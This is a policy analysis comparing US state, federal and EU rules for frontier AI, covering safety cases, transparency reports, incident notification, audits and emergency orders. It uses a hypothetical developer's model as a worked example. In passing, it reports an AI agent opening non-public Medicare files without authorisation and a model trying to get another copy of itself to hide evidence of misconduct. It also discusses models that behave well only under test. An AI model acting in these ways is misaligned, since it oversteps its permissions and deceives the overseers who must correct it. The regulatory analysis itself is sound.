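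Developers that operate in both the EU and California will want to test only once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" risk to cover both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic ones. A company can sensibly use the same tests for both, but the EU Code, unlike California's rules, also requires it to justify the risk that remains.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. At the estimated probability of 1 in 5,000 a year, an attack that kills 10,000 people has an expected loss of 2 lives a year. US agencies often value preventing one death at about $13 million, which makes that loss about $26 million a year. For an attack that kills a million people, the expected loss would be 200 lives, or $2.6 billion, a year. Marlow's revenue is nearly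 $7 billion a year, and its customers presumably get more from its products than they pay, so Marlow 3 would probably pass in either case.

By this reasoning, a model can pass simply because it is popular, while a less successful company could fail with the same model and filters. An assessor might reasonably give extra weight to a disaster that kills a million people at once, but the bill's definition doesn't specify whether to do so. The people who gain from the model may also differ from those at risk from an attack.

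The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also affects what Marlow has to show, because it excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model. Marlow can therefore discount anything a novice could find in a textbook, but it can't discount an answer just because a rival's chatbot also gives it. Advice on a failed experiment is harder to classify, because each fact in it may be in a textbook even though the diagnosis of that particular failure is not.

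In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Negotiators also aimed to let the government block the release of models it considered unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also be able to request proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", so it is unclear how Marlow 3 would fare.

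Those talks later stalled. In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same day a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier to sue developers for damages. Under such a law, a court would consider Marlow's precautions only after somebody had been harmed.

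### Whether the duty amounts to a ban

If nobody knows what evidence would show that a frontier model is safe, a law that forbids release without that evidence is a ban in practice. Supporters of safety cases concede much of this. Buhl and colleagues write that researchers do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous abilities. Clymer and colleagues give sixteen examples of arguments, and none gets top marks for all three of practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that safety cases for frontier AI differ significantly from established practice in other industries.

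The numbers also support the objection. By the rule for clean results, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a disaster to show through tests alone that the yearly chance of one is below 1 in 10 million. Aircraft designers avoid this problem by combining parts that fail independently. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, all three fail together once in a million times. But an AI developer can't assume that its filters are independent. Wording that gets past one may get past the others, and if it always does, three filters are no better than one.

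The objection is strongest against a law that requires a precise calculation showing very low risk before any release. Legislators can instead require stronger evidence for more dangerous models and wider releases. The table shows one possible scheme.

| What testing finds | What the developer must show | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Even a fine-tuned copy is far from being dangerous | Test records, and reasons to trust the tests | Carry out better tests |
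| The model could give serious help to an attacker | Safeguards that withstand outside testers | Release only to customers it has checked |
| Only safeguards prevent a disaster with mass deaths | Several separate safeguards, continuous monitoring and answers to a risk case | Restrict the model to secure internal systems while it gathers evidence |

Marlow could start by giving 200 companies access to Marlow 3 after verifying their identities. That would remove much of the risk from anonymous novices and give Marlow evidence of how people use the model. If its argument for a public release failed, Marlow would then make a smaller release and could try again. Regulators could begin with guidelines and turn them into fixed requirements as methods improve, as Clymer and colleagues recommend. Regulators could also set a lower maximum probability for worse outcomes.

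OpenAI has accepted a version of this duty for its own training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

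The guidelines include a procedure for disagreement, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. After the training team writes its case, someone from another team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI has to start a plan for pausing all affected runs.

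The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external release, so they would not settle whether Marlow 3's filters are good enough for the public. But they answer part of the objection, because a company can follow them without knowing how to prove that a model is safe. OpenAI had already acted on a similar principle in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it ran smaller ones to gather more evidence about the model's behaviour.

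By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company wrote that it had also required stronger evidence throughout training and reviewed safety before a model moved from research to internal use and again before release. It said that these requirements slow down its releases, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

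That is fairly good evidence that a duty to make a safety case need not stop development. It is weaker evidence that developers could meet a legal duty, because OpenAI wrote the standard, judges its own cases and can change the rules. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though, that in November OpenAI engaged four outside groups to do assessments "complementing our safety cases". A government reviewer might be much harder to satisfy than a colleague. OpenAI might also gain from a law modelled on its own procedures if smaller competitors could not afford to follow them.

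The blogger thezvi takes a similar view of the September guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He writes that adopting them fully would put the company far ahead of where it is now, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his concerns is that developers work through lists of known risks. Marlow has the same problem with its biologists' list, since answering every item thoroughly does not help with a danger that nobody listed.

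OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers accept graded limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability. The limits could change as safety methods improve. At the first limit, the main question would be how well people can monitor the model.

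The company would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Like the loss in a training log, perplexity would give little warning of an improvement limited to biology. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. Shared standards might at least reduce disputes over what counts as good evidence, and BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI wants them partly for that reason.

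Graded standards do not fully answer the objection for developers who publish their models' parameters. The start-up in the earlier examples can't rely on filters or account checks, because anyone who downloads its model can remove them. Once fine-tuning reveals a dangerous ability, the inability argument fails and the start-up has no safeguards to cite instead. It could retrain the model without the relevant material, or offer the model only through its own servers. If it did neither, a duty to demonstrate safety would probably prevent the release. Legislators who want that result should say so in the law, and those who don't would have to accept more risk from open models.

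The objection also still applies to any developer's most capable models. If a model could help kill millions of people and nobody can tell how well its safeguards work, an honest reviewer would have to refuse a public release, perhaps for years. That would ban the model's release, although the developer could continue research under secure conditions. A vague standard would make such bans harder to predict, since one reviewer might refuse nearly every model for lack of certainty while another accepted almost any well-written case. Published examples of cases that passed and failed, with dangerous details removed, would help developers understand what they had to show.

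## Publishing reports and notifying incidents

California, New York and Illinois all require the same four kinds of document from a company such as Marlow, but none of these states requires a safety case. The company must publish two of the documents, a safety framework and a transparency report on each new model. It sends the other two to the government in confidence, one on the risks of internal use and one on any critical safety incidents. Illinois also requires independent audits, and New York requires a separate disclosure from large developers.

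### The safety framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover. Among other things, Marlow has to describe how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it then takes, how it protects unreleased parameters, and how it manages the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use. Marlow decides what its answers are and posts the framework on its own website, without needing an official's approval. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

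New York's wording is slightly stricter. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it handles each one. A page of general principles would therefore be harder to defend in New York.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The U.S. House of Representatives text would also bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. Developers would renew the statement each year and list their main owners and three contacts in it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls this the first federal registry of frontier developers. Registration differs from licensing because the registration clause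 does not mention a power to reject a complete statement.

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice give their framework to the AI Office. They publish a summary only where the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### The transparency report

Marlow must publish its transparency report by the time it releases Marlow 3 in July. California requires seven items from every frontier developer: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items covers testing. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps they took under their framework. They can meet these requirements with a system card that includes all this information. The start-up in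 the earlier examples has no revenue, so it must publish only the seven items, although its model may be as capable as Marlow's.

The FRONTIER Act does not close that gap. Every frontier developer must report its risk assessments, but only those made under a safety framework. The start-up does not need to have a framework, so it could truthfully report that it had made no such assessments.

How much readers learn from Marlow's report depends on what counts as a summary. Marlow could write that it tested the model's help with pathogen work, found the risk acceptable with filters on, and used an outside evaluator for part of the work. Readers would not learn that the model scored 41%, that a fine-tuned copy scored 58%, or that Marlow had tried only 300 requests against the filters. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 draft of SB 53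 would have required developers to publish the actual results, along with how much access outside evaluators got and what limits the developer placed on them. A developer that released a model despite a catastrophic risk would also have had to publish its reasoning.

The FRONTIER Act would require machine-readable summaries, which would make companies easier to compare if they reported the same measurements. It would also let a developer delay publication when it releases a model confidentially for security reasons, provided the Under Secretary gets the report first.

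### What a developer may black out

California and New York let Marlow redact its published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. These states require Marlow to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It could probably meet this requirement by writing, "We removed the laboratory step with which the model helped most, because naming it could help an attacker." Writing only "We removed confidential information" would probably be insufficient, since it gives no real reason.

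Neither state automatically receives the unredacted version, which stays in Marlow's files. The FRONTIER Act would require Marlow to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so an official could see whether a supposed trade secret was really an embarrassing test result. But the bill also adds a ground for redaction, the protection of a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". Marlow could use it to remove most of what a reader would want to know about its filters.

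These clauses apply only to documents developers publish, and confidential filings have different protection. California allows only staff who need to know the contents to see internal-use reports, and exempts both kinds of filing from public-records requests, as the text on Counsel Stack shows. In the EU, signatories may leave sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard out of their public summaries, but the AI Office sees the full documents.

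### Summaries of internal use

Large developers in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they inform the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. In New York, developers can use a different schedule only if the new office in the Department of Financial Services agrees, and the FRONTIER Act would similarly require the Under Secretary's agreement.

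The three-month interval is long compared with the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Marlow's engineers start using Marlow 3 in May, and the public gets it in July. If Marlow files at the end of March, June and September, the state receives only one summary covering internal use before the release, and that summary may cover only a few weeks of it. The duty applies to "any assessment", so Marlow would have nothing to summarise for a quarter in which it assessed nothing, though its framework must explain how it assesses these risks.

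The July 2025 draft would have required developers to publish these assessments. Keeping them confidential may make developers more frank, but customers and researchers then cannot tell whether a company has filed any.

### Incident definitions and deadlines

A Californian incident notice gives the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can file one too. The office may pass developers' notices on to the governor, the legislature, federal agencies or other state agencies. In New York, the recipients may include the attorney general, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

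The three state definitions cover the same four kinds of event as the FRONTIER Act, but in two of them someone must already have died or been injured.

| Text | What a developer must report | Deadline and start of the clock | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Theft of, changes to or unauthorised access to parameters, if it causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, if it causes death or injury; deception that subverts the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority such as the police |
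| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours as in California | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general; in the 24-hour case, as in California |
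| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach; death; serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental-rights obligations | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively, from learning of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The same four kinds as California, but with no injury needed for theft of parameters or loss of control | 72 hours from learning facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours from discovery if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Under Secretary; in the 24-hour case, a law enforcement agency |
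| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access; theft or credible attempted theft of parameters; certain dangerous capabilities; near misses | 7 days from knowing or reasonably believing; sooner for imminent or ongoing serious harm | Secretary of Commerce |

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, still counts theft of parameters as an incident only if it results in death or injury. The table's wording of the notification deadlines comes from the earlier, engrossed version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The same 72-hour and 24-hour limits appear in the sponsor's statement on the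 signed law, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9477 and shows that it was referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would choose which models the bill covers after consulting developers and other experts.

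### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

These six texts may not have applied. Two are bills, the New York and Illinois duties had not begun, and it is unclear how far California's law or the EU's rules cover an event in Australia. As an exercise, we can suppose that each text applied to OpenAI and the agent's model, that nobody was hurt, and that OpenAI sent its notice of 10 September to the right authority.

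OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report under the three state laws. The files were not model parameters, and there was no injury. Only the deception item could apply, and opening the files would not be enough. The agent would also have had to deceive OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

The FRONTIER Act is harder to apply because it covers any "loss of control" without defining the term. If the agent went beyond what OpenAI had authorised, a cautious lawyer would report the event. OpenAI could reply that it had been able to stop the agent at any time and so never lost control. Under the EU Code, the event would be reportable if it was a serious cybersecurity breach, which would depend on what the files contained and how the agent got to them. The Commission would also have to accept that EU rules covered the event.

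Moran's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), lists a model's attempt to "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges" as a reportable incident. OpenAI would have had to report its model's behaviour unless that behaviour arose only in a test designed to provoke it, occurred outside normal deployment, and gave no sign of how the model would behave in ordinary use.

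The exact day in August when OpenAI learned of the event affects only one row of the next table. For texts that probably did not require a notice, the table gives the date one would have been due if they had required it.

| Text | Reportable? | Due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Due if it learned on 31 August | Would 10 September be late? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not | 16 August | 15 September | Only if it learned before 26 August |
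| New York and Illinois | Probably not | 4 August | 3 September | Yes |
| EU Code, cybersecurity breach | Possibly | 6 August | 5 September | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Arguably | 4 August | 3 September | Yes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes | 8 August | 7 September | Yes |

### Definitions that leave out the warning signs

Developers must notify California of stolen parameters only if the theft results in death or injury. If a foreign government copied Marlow 3 tomorrow, Marlow would owe the state no notice until someone died or was injured as a result, perhaps a year later, when it would be too late for the notice to help prevent that harm. The 24-hour rule does not solve this, because it applies only to an event that already meets the definition. Of the four kinds of event, only deception by a model can qualify before anyone has been harmed.

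The July 2025 draft covered theft of parameters even if no one was injured, loss of control that damaged property, and deception whether or not it increased catastrophic risk. The laws' test of increased risk leaves much to the developer's judgement. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misconduct resemble the deception the laws describe, but a developer could decide in good faith that the attempts had not materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and not report them.

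The EU has a similar gap. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The list omits theft of a model's parameters and cases where a model escapes its developer's control but does no damage. The Code partly fills this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches, including the removal of parameters by the model itself. But Meta, which did not sign the Code, could argue that a theft that has not yet caused harm is not a serious incident under the Act. The Act's definition also refers to an AI "system", meaning a product built around a model, so developers could dispute whether it covers a model tested on its own.

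### Clocks that reward slow detection

All six deadlines are counted from when the developer learns of an incident. If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare access on the day it happened, California's 15 days would have ended on 3 July and a 72-hour limit on 21 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, which made every deadline at least 44 days later. A company that checks its agents' logs once a quarter therefore gets a later deadline than one that checks them every night.

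Because developers can't report incidents they don't know about, legislators can require them to look for incidents. California requires a developer's framework to describe how it identifies incidents, but the law sets no minimum standard. A rule that developers review agents' access to outside systems within a week, for example, would have revealed the Medicare case in June. Requiring notices to include both the date of the incident and the date of discovery would also help. California's form collects only the incident date, so officials can't tell whether a notice arrived on time. Moran's bill calls for the date or approximate period of discovery.

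The start of the notification period is also open to some dispute. New York gives two starting points joined by "or", and a developer might claim the later one, when it finished its inquiry and decided that an incident had occurred. The sensible reading is whichever comes first, because otherwise a long internal inquiry would postpone the duty to notify. Illinois's engrossed text and the FRONTIER Act avoid this ambiguity by starting the period only from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

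### Too little detail and too many reports

Marlow could report its September login by writing, "A model in internal use accessed an outside system. We have contained the problem." This statement is short and plain, and might satisfy California's form with a date and a reason added, if the event qualified. It would not help other companies find out whether their own agents behave the same way. Developers in the three states may amend a notice later but do not have to. Moran's bill would require them to send further reports as they learned more and to describe any known safeguard failure or security flaw.

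Lawyers have good reason to keep a notice vague if a court might later read it. Moran's bill would bar the use of a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Governments could still act on the danger, and victims could still sue using evidence they obtained elsewhere. That seems a reasonable exchange for more candid reports, although agencies would find it harder to punish a developer for misconduct they learned of only from its report.

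Moran's definition is so broad that developers would probably over-report. If Marlow's staff gave agents 200,000 tasks a day, and agents tried to get around a safeguard in 1 task in 1,000, Marlow would have to file about 1,400 reports a week. Most would be trivial, and officials could easily miss the one about another firm's server. However, the bill directs the Secretary to minimise duplication and undue burden, which might allow Marlow to report routine attempts together and send separate notices only when an agent reaches an outside system.

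The same bill covers some discoveries that the other texts do not. Developers must report certain dangerous capabilities even if nothing has gone wrong, so Marlow might have to report its May pathogen test within seven days if it thought the help its model gave could pose a serious risk to public safety. A near miss is also reportable if only luck or somebody outside the company prevented serious harm.

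### Filing the same event several times

Once all three states' requirements apply, a developer whose incident qualifies in each state would have to notify New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California within 15 days. Since the states' definitions match, the developer could prepare one notice by the earliest deadline and send it to every recipient. The EU's form and the two federal bills use different definitions, so the developer would have to analyse the event again for each.

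The state laws provide a way to reduce this work. California may designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and a developer can then meet the state duty by declaring that it intends to follow the federal rule and doing so. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California's law. New York has a similar clause. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois's emergency agency must list equivalent federal requirements on its website, and that the list can also cover audits and risk mitigation. These clauses help developers only once a suitable federal rule exists, and they do not let one state accept another's form. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal notices, which would remove the need for a second filing.

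### SB 53's first year

Outsiders have no official count of the incident notices California has received. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the emergency office's first annual report as due on 1 January 2027. That report will contain only anonymised totals, and because the law covers so few companies, the office may have to omit most of the detail to avoid identifying one. If a developer failed to file a notice, the attorney general might learn of it only from an employee. CalMatters (2025) notes that the law protects staff whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents.

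The best-known dispute so far concerns a published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied.

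The allegation does not appear to have led to a court ruling. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so the case would depend on how a court interpreted OpenAI's wording. A developer can rewrite an unclear sentence and publish its reasons within 30 days, but this would settle the meaning only for future models, not for one it had already released. A vague framework is also harder to violate than a precise one, so a developer that expects disputes has a reason to promise less.

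## Having the reports checked by outsiders

The Midas Project had only OpenAI's published documents as evidence when it accused the company of breaking its own safety framework. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have checked what the company did before it released the model. Legislators have proposed three kinds of outside check. A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its framework. An adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and safeguards reduce risk enough. In government testing, officials examine the model themselves, usually before release.

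### What each check would find at Marlow

Suppose Marlow's framework lets it release any model that scores below 50% on the pathogen questions. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, would require Marlow to hire a compliance auditor every year. The auditor could compare the 300 transcripts with the reported score of 41%, confirm which checkpoint the testers used, and find out who approved the release. The auditor would also have to assess Marlow's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to enforce it.

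An outside audit could expose a skipped test or a hidden failure. But the auditor would have no reason to object to a fine-tuned copy scoring 58%, because the framework doesn't mention fine-tuning, so it would report that Marlow had substantially complied.

An annual audit may also come long after the decisions it examines. An auditor who arrives the following spring has to rely on whatever Marlow wrote down in May, and the right to see records doesn't help if Marlow never made any. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

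An adequacy assessor could ask about matters that the framework leaves out. It might object that 300 requests are too few to test the filters, or that one person can open ten accounts. Assessments under the bill would also cover internal use, so the assessor could question Marlow's decision to let its engineers use the model from May. The weakness of an assessment is that it depends heavily on judgement. Each applicant for an assessor's licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and two licensed assessors might reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

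Government testers can use secret information. An intelligence agency may know the step at which most groups trying to make a pathogen fail, and could test whether a model helps with that step. It could also run the same test on every company's model. But testing a finished model reveals little about how a company makes decisions or how its staff use the model internally.

| Check | What it could find at Marlow | What it would probably miss |
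|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | A skipped test, an unreported failure, a release that nobody approved | The framework's silence on fine-tuning |
| Adequacy assessment | Weak account checks, too few filter tests, risky internal use | A danger that neither Marlow nor the assessor thought of |
| Government testing | Help with a step that only intelligence agencies know to be difficult | Poor management, and anything that happens after the test |

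None of the three would reliably catch a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them. But an auditor or assessor who can read records of ordinary internal use has a better chance than someone who only runs tests.

### The FRONTIER Act's 30-day cycle

Only very large developers would need an adequacy assessor. The assessor would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. Suppose it reports on 1 July that Marlow's account checks are too weak, and recommends verifying customers' identities.

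| Date | Day | What has to happen by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | 0 | The assessor sends its report to Marlow and to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time |
| 15 July | 14 | Marlow tells the assessor what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendations |
| 22 July | 21 | The assessor gives Marlow a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate |
| 31 July | 30 | Marlow sends the Under Secretary the main findings, the opinion and its framework, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment |

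Marlow could release Marlow 3 on 10 July, in the middle of this cycle. It could reply on 15 July that it will start checking identities next year and receive an opinion that this is inadequate. It could then forward the opinion on 31 July and keep selling the model. The bill penalises a very large developer that fails to hire an assessor, give it access, answer it or publish its report. It does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations or obtain a favourable opinion.

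The Under Secretary's regulations might add one, because they must include "provisions regarding circumstances mandating corrective action". But that phrase appears among the rules for licensing assessors, so it could refer to assessors who do poor work.

The public would also learn less than the government. Marlow would have to publish the assessment but not the later opinion on its reply, so customers could read that the assessor recommended identity checks but not that Marlow's reply fell short. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and the 30-day cycle illustrates her concern.

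The cycle can start early. If new information undermines a favourable finding, the assessor must report this within seven days, and Marlow must respond to the Under Secretary within 21 days after that. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after the September login. If the assessor concludes that a model's risk is unacceptable and imminent, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can stop the model.

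### Emergency orders

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover development and internal use as well as release. Marlow would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, but the Secretary could skip both if the danger was too immediate to wait.

Marlow would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. Courts could review the order at this stage only on constitutional grounds.

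A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. To keep the model off the market longer, the Secretary must issue a final order before then. If Marlow requests its hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes all 30 days to decide, only five days remain. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new finding based on current facts. Marlow 3 could therefore be unavailable for 135 days before the first renewal.

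Marlow could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it, and wilfully defying it would be a crime. Marlow could also ask the Secretary to lift the order and get an answer within 14 days.

The scope of this power depends on a loose definition. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a large enough disaster, and an imminent one as "present or impending". On a literal reading, any catastrophic risk that exists today is "present", so the Secretary might act against Marlow's weak account checks even if no attack is expected. Marlow would reply that "imminent" must add a further requirement. If a court agreed, the government could do little about a model that an assessor had found inadequate but not immediately dangerous.

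Under Anthropic's draft, only a federal judge could order a halt, and a judge is less likely than a cabinet member to favour or punish a company for political reasons. But the Commerce Department would need to have a case ready to present to the judge, so good assessment reports would matter more than under the House bill.

### Government review before release

MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which would require the government to examine powerful models before anyone can release them. Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the bill on 10 November 2026 with Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day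 extension, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, which the FRONTIER Act does not require. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects developers from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed agency fell behind. The bill would probably not have stopped Marlow's engineers from using Marlow 3 in May, because it requires a review before release, not before internal use.

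President Trump's order of 2 June provides only for voluntary access for up to 30 days before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, according to MeriTalk.

Senate attempts to go further have failed so far. One bill would have given reviewers access 45 days before release, which would have delayed any model that was otherwise ready, but opponents blocked it in September. In talks on a duty of care, which later stalled, negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

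Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a full permit system. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their right to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. High-risk systems would need to be tested in isolated government facilities and then receive federal approval before release. Jayapal has published the proposal as a framework but has not introduced it as a bill.

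### State audits and European powers

Of the three states with frontier safety laws, only Illinois requires outside audits, which will be annual and begin in 2028. The FRONTIER Act as introduced could prevent them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan's revision of 19 November would spare state laws more protective than the federal one.

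Somebody would then have to decide what "more protective" means. An annual audit might add little for a very large developer that already has a federal assessor, but it might add a lot for a company that the federal duties barely apply to.

Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches, and neither became law that year. One of them, SB 813, would have let developers voluntarily seek certification for their models from state-approved private bodies, and would have given certified developers some protection against injury claims in court. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations, backed the bill. Fathom wants private assessors to compete under public supervision because it thinks private bodies can update their methods faster than a legislature can.

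The FRONTIER Act uses the same kind of organisation but makes assessments compulsory for the largest developers. It gives legal protection to the assessor instead of the developer.

AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report misconduct. It would not have required any developer to have an audit, but a public register would have made it easier to spot auditors with a record of poor work.

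The European Commission's August information requests could lead to closer checks. If the replies are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the developer's servers, or access to the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses.

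This gives the Commission more power over a released model than California has under SB 53. But the AI Act does not require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before release, so the Commission may check a model only after the public has been using it for months.

### Too few qualified assessors

According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The capacity problem seems real. Three outside investigators spent six days on a single incident, the Hugging Face attack, and had to leave major questions out of scope. If continuous assessment took 15 full-time specialists per company, assessing six very large developers would take 90. Those specialists could work for the developers instead, probably for higher pay.

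The FRONTIER Act allows for a shortage of assessors by delaying the duty to hire one. Very large developers have until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an assessor with room for a client. If nobody qualifies, the duty never begins. Even without a shortage, it would start slowly. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due in late August. If the first licence followed in November, developers would have until November 2028 to hire an assessor, and the first report might not arrive until May 2029.

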